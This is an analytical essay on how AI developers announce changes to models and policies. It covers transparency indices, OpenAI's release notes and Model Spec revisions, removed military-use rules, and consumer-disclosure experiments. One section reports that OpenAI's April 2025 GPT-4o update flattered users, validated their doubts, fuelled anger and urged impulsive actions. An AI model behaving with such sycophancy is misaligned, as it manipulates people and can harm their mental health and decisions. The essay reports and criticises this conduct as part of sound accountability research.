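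In the broadest survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen developers, rather than individual documents, on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data. They asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for the six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

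Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. These drops don't only reflect changes in disclosure, because the researchers also changed the test. They updated the indicators and raised the bar for several, so a company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points. They also added companies, including xAI, that scored poorly.

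In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it did not, and this loss of information doesn't depend on the scoring. Wan and colleagues found it because they had kept the earlier answers, which few other readers will have done.

One of the index's indicators in 2023 and 2024 was whether a developer documents a changelog for its model. But a developer can satisfy this indicator with an incomplete changelog, so the score doesn't show whether readers could have learned about a particular change.

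### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers usually publish system cards for major launches, and California's required transparency reports accompany new or substantially modified models. For smaller updates to existing models, a release note may be the only notice users get.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI headed that day's entry in its *Model Release Notes* "Improvements to GPT-4o". It wrote that it had adjusted when the model saves memories and had improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which it said made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes".

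Users got a sycophantic model, one that tries too hard to please. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

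By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its release note of 29 April, OpenAI said that it had reverted the update because of "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)", which gave users a clearer idea of how the model had behaved than the whole entry of 25 April.

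OpenAI couldn't have announced the sycophancy because it hadn't found it before release. Its tests of the model's behaviour looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. But OpenAI left some relevant facts that it did know out of the note. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said may have contributed to the problem. Some of its expert testers had also said that the model "felt" slightly off. These facts would have given users a reason to watch for odd behaviour and report it, even though they weren't enough to predict the sycophancy.

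In its post of 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to tell users about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations when it announced incremental updates, as it did for major launches. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that it looked as if users were "finally going to get release notes".

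Near the end of the same post, OpenAI made a weaker promise to "try to communicate even subtle changes" if they could make a meaningful difference to how people use ChatGPT. Unlike the first version, which covers every update, this one commits OpenAI only to try, and only for changes it considers meaningful. A reader checking whether OpenAI kept its promise first has to choose which version to check against.

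### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's later notices show that it partly kept the promise. The table lists six, including one from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's entries, and one from OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers.

| Date of notice | Change | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model | The purpose of the update and the reason for withdrawing it | The kinds of content that had caused concern |
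| 7 June 2025 | OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode | The improvements and the known limitations | How often the problems occurred |
| 4 February 2026 | OpenAI had reduced the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking | The dates, the settings affected and which cut was a mistake | The size of the cuts |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant and removed a writing workspace | The improvements, the removal and the replacement | Any known limitations of the new style |
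| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering | The direction of the change and which users it affected | Any known limitations |
| 24 November 2026 | OpenAI updated the chat model it offers to developers | That the model had changed | How its behaviour had changed |

OpenAI has been worst at keeping its promise to include known limitations. These release notes contain nine entries from May 2025 to October 2026 that announce changes to how models already in ChatGPT behave or respond. Only the entry on voice mode lists known limitations. In it, OpenAI warned that audio quality might drop slightly and that users might occasionally hear sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The other eight describe improvements. OpenAI may have known of no limitations in some of those cases, but it didn't say so.

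OpenAI also made some changes without promptly recording them in these notes. About a month after the promise, it deployed the o4-mini update in the table and withdrew it less than a week later, but the notes have no entry for the deployment. OpenAI could have announced the update in its separate ChatGPT release notes, but someone following only the model notes would have learned of the update and its withdrawal at the same time.

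The cuts to thinking time are a more serious case. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, and users of GPT-5.2 could choose how long it spent doing this. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time at two settings, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the Extended setting by accident. OpenAI didn't mention either reduction in these notes until 4 February, 25 days later, when it restored the Extended setting. It couldn't have announced the accidental reduction before noticing it, but the other reduction was deliberate. People who relied on the Standard setting for difficult work had reason to want to know that the model was spending less time on their questions.

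The October 2026 entry on GPT-6 is much better. OpenAI wrote that it was reducing "overly flattering language" for Free, Go and signed-out users. It added that the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers was unchanged, and that the update would affect them only if they reached their message limit and ChatGPT switched them to another model. A subscriber who noticed a change in the main model's tone that week could therefore tell that this update hadn't caused it.

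The November entry for developers was less helpful. It concerns "chat-latest", a name developers can put in their software to get the latest model from ChatGPT. When OpenAI updates that model, a developer's product can start to behave differently even though the developer has changed nothing. OpenAI warned that it would update the model regularly and recommended other models for finished products. But the entry does not describe what developers should look for after this update.

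OpenAI defended vague release notes in August 2024. It jokingly described an update to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then said that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. This defence is partly right, because OpenAI chooses when to retire a model but has to discover how an update affects millions of different conversations. Its entries on retirements are far more precise than those on behaviour. In May 2026, it gave the dates on which o3 and GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT and said that nothing would change for developers using its API, which lets other software use the models. The difficulty of describing changes in behaviour can excuse a vague description, but it doesn't excuse announcing a deliberate change late or not at all.

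### The Model Spec and the models' behaviour

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". Editing the Spec does not change a model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model to follow the new text, so a notice about an edit should make clear whether OpenAI has done so.

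On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It explained the revision in a post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to the news outlet CNA, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to share the results of that work but gave no date.

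Readers who have seen this caveat won't assume that ChatGPT already does reliably what the new Spec describes. In one of the Spec's examples, according to Infobae, a person asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

But OpenAI left the caveat out of its release note, as copied by Releasebot. It wrote there that the update "adjusts some behavioral defaults". Most of the other entries on the page describe what OpenAI's products now do, so a reader could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT's defaults had changed that day. The note links to the post, but the caveat is short enough to include in both.

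The problem will recur, because OpenAI said in an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that it would not write a blog post for every update to the Spec. When there is no post, the release note and the changelog are the obvious places for a caveat about current models.

OpenAI could also have told readers roughly how large the gap was. On its alignment blog, OpenAI has published scores for how well its models comply with the Spec, and several of the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. It pointed out that some of the improvement over older models was to be expected, because it had changed the Spec since training them. By the same reasoning, a model's score could fall after a revision even if the model behaved exactly as before. If OpenAI scored its current models against both the old and the new text, readers could see which parts of the revision were still only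 aims.

Sometimes the model changes before the Spec does. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was updating GPT-5 Instant to recognise and support people in distress, but it did not expand the Spec's guidance on mental health until 27 October. A reader who used the Spec's date to date the new behaviour would have placed it too late in this case and too early in the previous example.

### How OpenAI described the new text

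Readers of the October 2026 notices also needed to know which aims OpenAI had added and dropped. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the notices didn't leave out a major reversal. But two of the changes he found are hard to recognise from OpenAI's summaries.

The first concerns side effects, such as an AI agent deleting a file that its task did not require it to touch. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that models should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. In October 2026, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from root level to user level.

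In its release note, OpenAI wrote only that the update "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects". In its changelog, it wrote that the update makes the principle "a user-level principle", but it did not give the old level. A reader who didn't know the old level might have thought that OpenAI had promoted the principle from a guideline, the weakest level.

The practical effect may be small. thezvi reports that when he asked Claude about the change, Claude told him it thought the change made no functional difference because of what users could already do. The new Spec also has a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if its task looks like a simulation or a test. But readers can't consider either point unless they know the level has changed. OpenAI handled a similar change better in September 2025, when it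 raised the top level of authority above the next one. In that release note, it gave the new order of all five levels and explained that the top two had been equal.

The second change is that OpenAI removed what it called "most detailed style guidance". thezvi found that OpenAI had dropped the old Spec's sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" but kept some of their content. He objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, though some readers will think he makes too much of a heading. Still, the word "style" suggests advice on tone and formatting, and few people who read only the release note would have guessed that OpenAI had dropped these sections.

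### Two usage rules that companies removed

Some companies set usage policies for their customers and also publish lists of things they themselves will not do. Both are short, and a single phrase can determine whether a company may work with an army.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including weapons development and "military and warfare". On 10 January, OpenAI rewrote the policy. It kept the ban on using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons, but removed the reference to the military. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. The news site The Intercept reported the removal on 12 January.

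OpenAI then explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. It said the old policy had left unclear whether such work was allowed. The old rule was indeed ambiguous, since one could read it as banning only military uses that carried a high risk of physical harm. But many customers would have read "military and warfare" as a ban on all work for armed forces, and an OpenAI vice-president, Anna Makanju, described it that month as essentially a blanket prohibition. On that reading, an army that used ChatGPT to summarise its maintenance records would have breached the old policy but not the new one. OpenAI therefore loosened the rule as well as clarifying it.

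The change in the text came before a larger change in practice. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on counter-drone systems. Readers who had learned in January only that the policy was clearer would have had little reason to expect this.

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications that the company itself would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles without the list. It now promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights, which preserves part of the old list in a softer form. But it can now develop weapons that it considers lawful, which the old principles ruled out.

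Google announced the new principles in a blog post by two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis. They wrote about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. They did not mention that Google had removed its pledge on weapons. The Washington Post reported the removal the same day. A careful reader might have guessed from these arguments that Google had become more willing to do military work, but would have needed the 2018 version to find out which promise Google had removed.

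### A ban that readers thought was new

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI merged several sets of usage rules into one list for all its products, and described the update that way. The list prohibited giving tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Many people misread the update, and posts on social media soon claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give legal or medical advice.

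Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health work, replied that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour had not changed. He was right about the main point, because OpenAI's previous policy already told developers not to provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the developers disclosed the use of AI.

The readers had also misunderstood what kind of rule it was. A usage policy governs what people do with a model's answers, so a ban on selling unreviewed medical advice doesn't mean ChatGPT will refuse to explain a blood test. OpenAI could have changed the rule without changing the model, or the reverse.

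Still, the text had changed. The old rule was in the section for people who build products with OpenAI's API, and the new one applied to everyone. OpenAI also loosened the requirement by replacing "review by a qualified professional" with the less definite "appropriate involvement" and dropping the condition about disclosing the use of AI from that sentence. Singhal's reply was accurate about ChatGPT's behaviour but too broad as a description of the policy.

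Readers could not tell from OpenAI's one-line description of the merger whether anything important had changed. OpenAI had described its rewrite in January 2024 in similarly general terms, and the people who suspected an important change then were right. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion in 2025 by adding that the restriction on professional advice was not new, that it now applied to all users, and that ChatGPT would continue to answer legal and medical questions as before.

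## Experiments on how people read notices of change

When OpenAI merged its usage rules in October 2025, many people wrongly concluded that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical questions. A case like this shows that readers can misunderstand a notice, but not how many do or whether other wording would have helped. Researchers can find out by giving similar groups of people different notices of the same change and asking each group what changed.

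Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people read notices of change to an AI safety policy. The closest evidence comes from privacy notices and consumer contracts, and especially from the credit-card notices that a contractor tested for the US Federal Reserve in 2008.

### How few people read the terms

Most people never open the documents that companies ask them to agree to. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review by Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, cites a study that tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 US households and found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. A technical report by the same team for the UK government puts the share of people who open terms or privacy policies at anywhere from less than 1% to roughly 20%.

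Many people who do open a document barely read it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented for the study. According to PCWorld, all of them were undergraduates from one large communication class, and the researchers told them their university was working with NameDrop. A "quick join" button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read at normal speed. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

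Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had planted clauses in the terms to see whether the students would notice them. One let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. They found that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

They later ran a similar study with 500 adults aged 50 or over. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that most of this group also accepted, under terms that required them to give up a kidney or another spare organ on request. Some of the 83% may have read the clause and assumed, correctly, that no court would enforce it, so the result doesn't prove that they all failed to read it.

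The terms didn't change in either study, so both are only indirect evidence about change notices. In the student study, people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read terms of service, both when they signed up and when a company changed them. NameDrop never changed its terms, so the result for changes must be based on what the students said about their habits. It is still a reason for a developer to keep a notice short, but it doesn't show that people who had stopped reading notices would start again if the notices were shorter.

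### The same protection as a gain or a loss

People who do read a notice may react more to the direction of a change than to the level of protection they end up with. *Sleights of Privacy* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments that measured how much personal information people disclosed after seeing a simple privacy notice. In the first experiment, the researchers kept the actual risk constant but offered some people more protection than before and others less. People disclosed more when a given level of protection was an improvement, and less when it was a reduction.

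This finding is more relevant to change notices than the NameDrop studies are, because every change notice compares an earlier situation with a later one. Suppose two AI developers both announce that they will test their models every three months. The first used to test once a year and the second every month. Their models are now equally well tested, but if people react as they did in the experiment, they will trust the first developer more. If neither notice gives the earlier interval, readers can't make the comparison, and the second developer will look as good as the first.

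A developer can also choose which earlier version of a policy to compare the new one with. If it tested monthly in 2024, yearly in 2025 and quarterly in 2026, it can truthfully describe the latest change as a fourfold increase from 2025 or as a cut to a third of the 2024 rate. The experiment suggests that readers would react differently to the two descriptions. The fairest comparison is usually with the version being replaced, because that is the promise readers were relying on. But a developer that weakened a rule last year and is now restoring half of it should mention the original rule as well.

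People may be right to care about the direction of a change. The researchers held the risk constant, but outside an experiment, a company that has just reduced a protection may well reduce it again. Readers who distrust the second developer may therefore be drawing a sensible conclusion about its future policy. This makes it more important to announce the direction of a change.

In their second experiment, Adjerid and his co-authors introduced simple misdirections that didn't change the risk but weakened the notice's effect on what people disclosed. Drawing on such results, three of the same researchers warned in *Gone in 15 Seconds* (Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte, 2013) that simple framing or misdirection might be enough to control the effect of transparency at will.

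AI developers' announcements contain plenty of material that could distract readers in this way, such as the long history in Anthropic's post on version 3.0. But the experiment does not establish that this history misled anyone. The researchers measured whether people gave away personal information, not whether they understood a text, and readers of Anthropic's post did not have to decide whether to give any away.

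### The credit-card notice of changed terms

Like AI developers, credit-card companies sometimes have to tell customers about a change when the customers mostly want to know something else. In the 2000s, most US card companies announced changed terms in a line on the monthly statement and enclosed a leaflet with the details. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules for these notices, worried that customers didn't notice the line or read the leaflet. The Federal Reserve (2007) published a sample notice of changed terms and proposed that companies announcing a change with a statement put a table of the most important changes on the statement itself.

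Its contractor, Macro International, first tested draft notices in interviews. *Design and Testing of Effective Truth in Lending Disclosures* (2008) reports on 25 interviews, each about 90 minutes long, in Philadelphia, Chicago and Los Angeles. Each person opened an envelope containing an invented card statement, some advertising and a leaflet about the change, and thought aloud while reading. About half remarked on the changes without prompting. When asked whether the statement mentioned any coming changes, almost everyone could find them.

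People found the notice more easily than they understood it. In the Chicago version, the changes would begin on 10 August but would affect purchases made after 10 July. All eight people thought the changes would begin in July. The contractor revised the form, and three weeks later in Los Angeles about half of the nine people got the equivalent date right. The revision also seems to have helped people understand that a new interest rate for purchases applied only to later purchases. Four of the five people who saw such a rate in Los Angeles understood this, compared with two of the four in Chicago. These groups are far too small for reliable percentages, but they were large enough to reveal a serious fault in the first version.

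AI policies often have several dates too, such as when the developer publishes a new version and when it takes effect, and each version covers particular models. A notice that gives only one of these details may leave readers to guess the others, and one that gives all three without labels could cause the same confusion as in Chicago.

Only one of the four people in Chicago who saw changed terms realised that the leaflet contained more detail, and only two of the five in Los Angeles did. This suggests that when a developer puts the good news in a short note and the qualifications behind a link, readers may miss the qualifications. OpenAI did this when it left the caveat about its current models out of its release note on the Model Spec. Clicking a link is easier than finding a leaflet in an envelope, though, so the share of readers who miss the details may be smaller online.

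Macro International then ran an experiment, which it described in a second report with the same title. In September 2008, interviewers recruited 1,022 people at shopping malls in seven places in the United States and paid them $5 each. They gave each person one of twelve versions of a card statement and asked them to review it as they would at home. In every version, the interest rate on new purchases was about to become 16.99%. Some versions included a table of the main changes. The rest had only a line referring people to the leaflet in the envelope.

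The interviewer then asked up to three questions, in this order: whether the terms of the account were about to change, whether the rate on new purchases would change, and what the new rate would be. Anyone who gave a wrong answer got no further questions and counted as not having understood the change.

| Where the notice was | With the table | Without the table |
|---|---|---|
| First page of the statement | 5.4% | 4.0% |
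| Second page of the statement | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| Both combined | 7.2% | 3.5% |

Twice as many people could give the new rate when they had the table. If the two groups were equal in size, that is about 37 of 511 people with the table and 18 of 511 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about 1 to 6.5 percentage points, so the table probably helped. But it helped only about one person in 27. More than nine in ten people with the table still didn't find the new rate, even though they could look at the statement while they answered.

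The table worked better on the second page, even though people in the earlier interviews had spent most of their time on the first. Macro International suggested that the order of the questions caused this. An earlier question had sent people to the second page, so some were probably still looking at it when the interviewer asked about changes. If so, the 9.0% includes people whom the interviewer had unintentionally led to the table, and 5.4% better indicates how the table would perform without help.

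The table also led some people to confuse the new rate on purchases with the current rate on cash advances. With the table, 57.6% could correctly give the cash-advance rate, compared with 62.4% without it. Putting the notice on the first page instead of the second also reduced the share who could give the penalty rate for late payment, from 57.8% to 50.8%. According to the contractor, the more percentages a statement contains, the more easily people mix them up. A developer that puts an old threshold beside a new one risks the same confusion and should clearly label which one now applies.

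Almost everyone found the changes in the interviews and almost nobody did in the malls, but the tasks were different. The interviewees had an hour and a half and were paid $75, and the recruiters had excluded people who couldn't give a thoughtful answer on the telephone. The interviewer also asked them directly whether the statement mentioned any changes. People in the malls had to work out the exact new rate during an interview of about 15 minutes. The interview results are closer to what a patient reader can learn from a notice, and the mall results to what a hurried reader will learn.

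The Federal Reserve kept the requirement. The summary of its final rule, *Truth in Lending*, says that creditors must summarise key terms when they change them. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Regulation Z Amendments for Open-End Credit Disclosures*, the Federal Reserve issued the rule on 18 December 2008, three days after the date on the contractor's reports. A gain of four percentage points is a modest basis for a national rule, but a table takes up little space and the banks already had the information in it. This argument is even stronger for AI developers, who don't have to fit their notices onto a printed statement.

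### Why a better format sometimes has no effect

The shoppers in the 2008 experiment also saw other changes of format, and the results varied widely.

| What varied | What people had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a penalty fee was on the front or back of a page | The fee for exceeding the credit limit | 68.7% on the front, 40.6% on the back |
| Whether the statement grouped transactions by type or listed them by date | The number of fees | 53.6% grouped, 28.1% by date |
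| The same | The fee that went with a particular cash advance | 80.9% grouped, 91.9% by date |
| Whether the statement had a second interest rate that included fees | The ordinary rate on cash advances | 53.4% with the second rate, 66.6% without it |
| Three layouts of the section on payments | The late fee | Between 63.0% and 64.6% for all three |
| Before and after reading how a bank allocates payments | The right answers to three questions about it | 17.7% before, 22.9% after |

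Where the information was and what was next to it mattered a great deal, but rearranging the section on payments made no difference. The results for grouping are the most useful for a change notice. People could count the fees more easily when the statement listed them together, but found it harder to connect each fee with the transaction that had caused it. Listing all weakened commitments in one place would similarly help readers see how many there are, but the developer should give the section number for each so that readers can find it in the policy.

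The last row is discouraging because most of these people still got at least one question wrong after reading a short explanation written for this purpose. About a fifth of those who had answered all three questions correctly beforehand got one wrong afterwards. Macro International suggested that they may have guessed right the first time, taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, or been confused by the explanation.

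Hogarth and Merry's *Designing Disclosures to Inform Consumer Financial Decisionmaking* reviews the Federal Reserve's tests of mortgage, credit-card and privacy notices. It concludes that small changes in wording can greatly improve understanding, but that some ideas are hard to convey even in plain language. It also finds that too much information distracts people from the most important parts, and that a format designed for paper may not work online. AI developers publish their notices on web pages, so this last finding is a reason for caution about all the credit-card results.

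Hogarth and Merry cite an estimate that testing a document with five people uncovers 80% of its problems and testing it with ten uncovers 90%. An AI developer could therefore find many of the faults in a draft notice in a day or two by asking a few people outside the company what they think has changed. But a test with ten people can't show what share of all readers will understand the notice. Hogarth and Merry recommend following such interviews with a larger test, because a revision that seemed to help a handful of people may not help the public.

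Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got more encouraging results with privacy policies. Kelley, Bresee and colleagues (2009) designed a label, modelled on the nutrition labels on food, that presents every company's policy in a table with the same rows and columns. In a laboratory, 24 people answered questions using either the label or ordinary privacy policies, and those with the label found the information faster and more accurately. The group then ran a larger study online. *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* (Crompton, 2010) reports that this study compared several formats, including a layered one in which a short summary leads to the full policy, and that the group concluded the standardised table was best.

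An earlier study by some of the same researchers had less favourable results. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested three formats with policies from six companies, measuring how accurately and how quickly people answered questions. People couldn't reliably understand the companies' practices in any of the formats. They answered faster with layered policies than with ordinary ones, but less accurately. This result matters for AI developers because many of them publish a kind of layered notice, with a short note above a long policy. People who rely on the short note may miss details in the policy that would correct their understanding.

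The most discouraging result comes from Ben-Shahar and Chilton's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), which tested the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for privacy notices, along with warning boxes that alert people only to the practices they would least expect. Ben-Shahar and Chilton concluded that none of the techniques helped to inform people or affected their behaviour, as quoted in a law firm's note on the study (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, 2016).

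Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book against mandatory disclosure, so a reader might suspect that he designed the experiment to fail. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, he and Chilton worried that people would distrust a result that matched the researchers' own expectations, so they circulated a draft of the paper to colleagues before collecting any data. This made it harder to adjust the analysis later to fit a preferred conclusion. Kelley and colleagues had an interest in the opposite result, because they were testing a label they had designed.

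Both results can be right, because the two groups had different reasons to look at the document. Kelley and colleagues gave people questions and asked them to find the answers. In the other experiment, people came across the notice while doing something else, which is how most of us come across privacy notices. A clear table mostly helps people who are looking for an answer. The shoppers in the credit-card experiment were somewhere in between, because they had to answer questions but didn't know in advance what the questions would be.

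The share of people a notice informs is roughly the share who open it multiplied by the share of those who understand it. If two people in a thousand open a notice and half of them understand it, it informs one in a thousand. A perfectly clear rewrite would raise that to two. Getting twenty people in a thousand to open the original notice would raise it to ten, if they understood it equally well. For a general audience, then, where a developer puts a notice may matter more than how well it is written, though the writing matters more for researchers and regulators, who will open it anyway.

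Ben-Shahar and Chilton's finding on behaviour is also less relevant to AI policies than their finding on comprehension. A privacy notice fails if people who would object to a practice go ahead anyway. Someone who reads that an AI developer has weakened a safeguard usually has nothing to decide immediately. They may not act on it until months later, when they write an article, choose a supplier or answer a government consultation, so a fair test of the notice is whether they know what the developer may now do.

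### How far the results apply to AI policies

Researchers have also studied readers of AI documents, though only a little. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people, some machine learning experts and others non-expert analysts who used models in their work, while they tried out standard and interactive model cards. Bracamonte and colleagues later studied how non-experts judged the information in a card. Neither study looked at changes between versions of a card, so they don't show whether readers would notice if a new version left out a limitation listed in the old one.

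No one appears to have tested what people learn about a revision when a language model summarises the policy for them. A reader who asks for a summary of only the new version can't learn from it that the developer has deleted a promise, however good the model is, because the promise is no longer in the text. To find out, the reader would have to supply the old version as well, or the notice would have to mention the deletion.

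The consumer studies are a poor guide to how many people read an AI developer's change notices. Shoppers skip licences because they face many contracts and can't negotiate any of them. Journalists and regulators read safety frameworks as part of their job, and one of them can inform thousands of other people. Within a day, Steven Adler noticed what OpenAI had left out of its April 2025 notices. Even if no one else had compared the documents, his criticism could still have reached *Fortune*'s readers.

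But experts don't always read carefully. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a survey of 144 computer security professionals in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In each region, fewer than 11% said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited. They may read a supplier's policy more carefully when they have to assess it for work. Still, a trade news report got OpenAI's list of risks wrong long after OpenAI announced that it had removed persuasion from the list.

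The exact percentages from the credit-card study don't apply to notices about safety policies either. A figure such as 7.2% depends on the layout of the statement, the order of the questions and how hard it is to pick out one interest rate among many. Someone who has followed Anthropic's framework for years would probably do much better with a notice about it, while someone who has never heard of capability thresholds might do worse. The broader finding that people often miss information in a second document seems more likely to hold for both kinds of reader, but nobody has checked.

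Experts may also be more or less sensitive to framing than the people in the privacy experiments. They may remember the old rule and so ignore a misleading comparison, or they may react more strongly to a reduction because they watch for signs that a company is going back on its word.

The safest inference is that vague wording leaves readers uninformed, because even a skilled reader can't recover a fact that the notice leaves out. Waldman (2018) quotes research by Reidenberg and colleagues, who concluded that ambiguous wording in privacy policies keeps the public from learning what companies do with data. In Zhu's audit of AI policies, even language-model coders with detailed instructions couldn't reliably agree on what a vague line in a notice had announced, so ordinary readers are unlikely to do better.

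An experiment on AI change notices would not be difficult or expensive. It could use Microsoft's switch from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least once a year. Half of the participants would read the line from Microsoft's changelog about "adjusting the update cadence", and the other half would read a line that gave both intervals. Everyone would then say whether Microsoft may now let eleven months pass between reviews. The experiment should also include a change that makes a policy stricter, to check that the clearer wording doesn't simply make people suspect that every change weakens a policy.

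The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

people, where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares who answer correctly in the two groups. If clearer wording raised the share from 40% to 60%, about 95 people in each group would be enough. An effect as small as that of the credit-card table, from 3.5% to 7.2%, would need nearly 580 in each.

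An experiment would be more useful if it recruited journalists, policy staff and business customers, and analysed each group separately. Members of the public would be easier to recruit, but they aren't the main readers of safety frameworks. Many of the journalists, policy staff and customers will already know about prominent revisions, so researchers would do better to invent a company and a policy, as Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch did with NameDrop.

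## Why a developer may prefer silence or vague wording

A developer has less reason to write a complete change notice if few readers will spot what it leaves out. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more than their customers about what they are selling. One of their best-known arguments implies that sellers shouldn't benefit from staying silent.

### The unravelling argument

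Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. Each has an official certificate with its score, which it can hang in the window or leave in a drawer. Diners know every restaurant has a certificate, and they pay more at a restaurant they think is cleaner.

If none of the five restaurants displays its certificate, diners expect the average score, 3, from each. The two that scored 4 and 5 can charge more by displaying theirs. Diners then realise that the other three scored lower, and expect less of them.

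| Scores of the silent restaurants | What diners expect from them | Who gains by displaying a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | The restaurants with 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The restaurant with 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | The restaurant with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with every restaurant except the worst displaying its certificate, even though no law requires it, so diners correctly assume the worst of a restaurant that doesn't display one.

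The argument assumes that diners can trust a certificate, that displaying it costs nothing, and that diners know a restaurant has a certificate even when it doesn't display it.

The first assumption holds fairly well for changes to the text of a safety framework, since anyone with both versions can check what the developer says about them. Claims about practice are harder to check. If a developer writes that an update "does not change how we test", outsiders usually have to take its word for it.

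The second assumption holds less well. A developer already knows what it changed, so listing the changes takes little work, but a precise statement may create legal risk or help an attacker. Fear of criticism, by contrast, is a reason for silence only if staying silent avoids the criticism. In the example, the restaurant with a score of 2 displays its embarrassing certificate because diners would otherwise think it had scored 1.

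It often can, because the third assumption fails. A diner who sees an empty window knows what is missing, but someone who reads a changelog with three entries can't tell that a fourth was left out. Most commitments that a notice doesn't mention are also unchanged. For version 3.1, for example, Anthropic fully announced three changes in its changelog and web note, and Zhu found only two changes among the other 58 commitments. A reader who assumed the worst about all 58 would have been wrong about 56 of them. It is therefore sensible to assume that any one unmentioned commitment is unchanged, and that assumption allows a silent change to go unnoticed.

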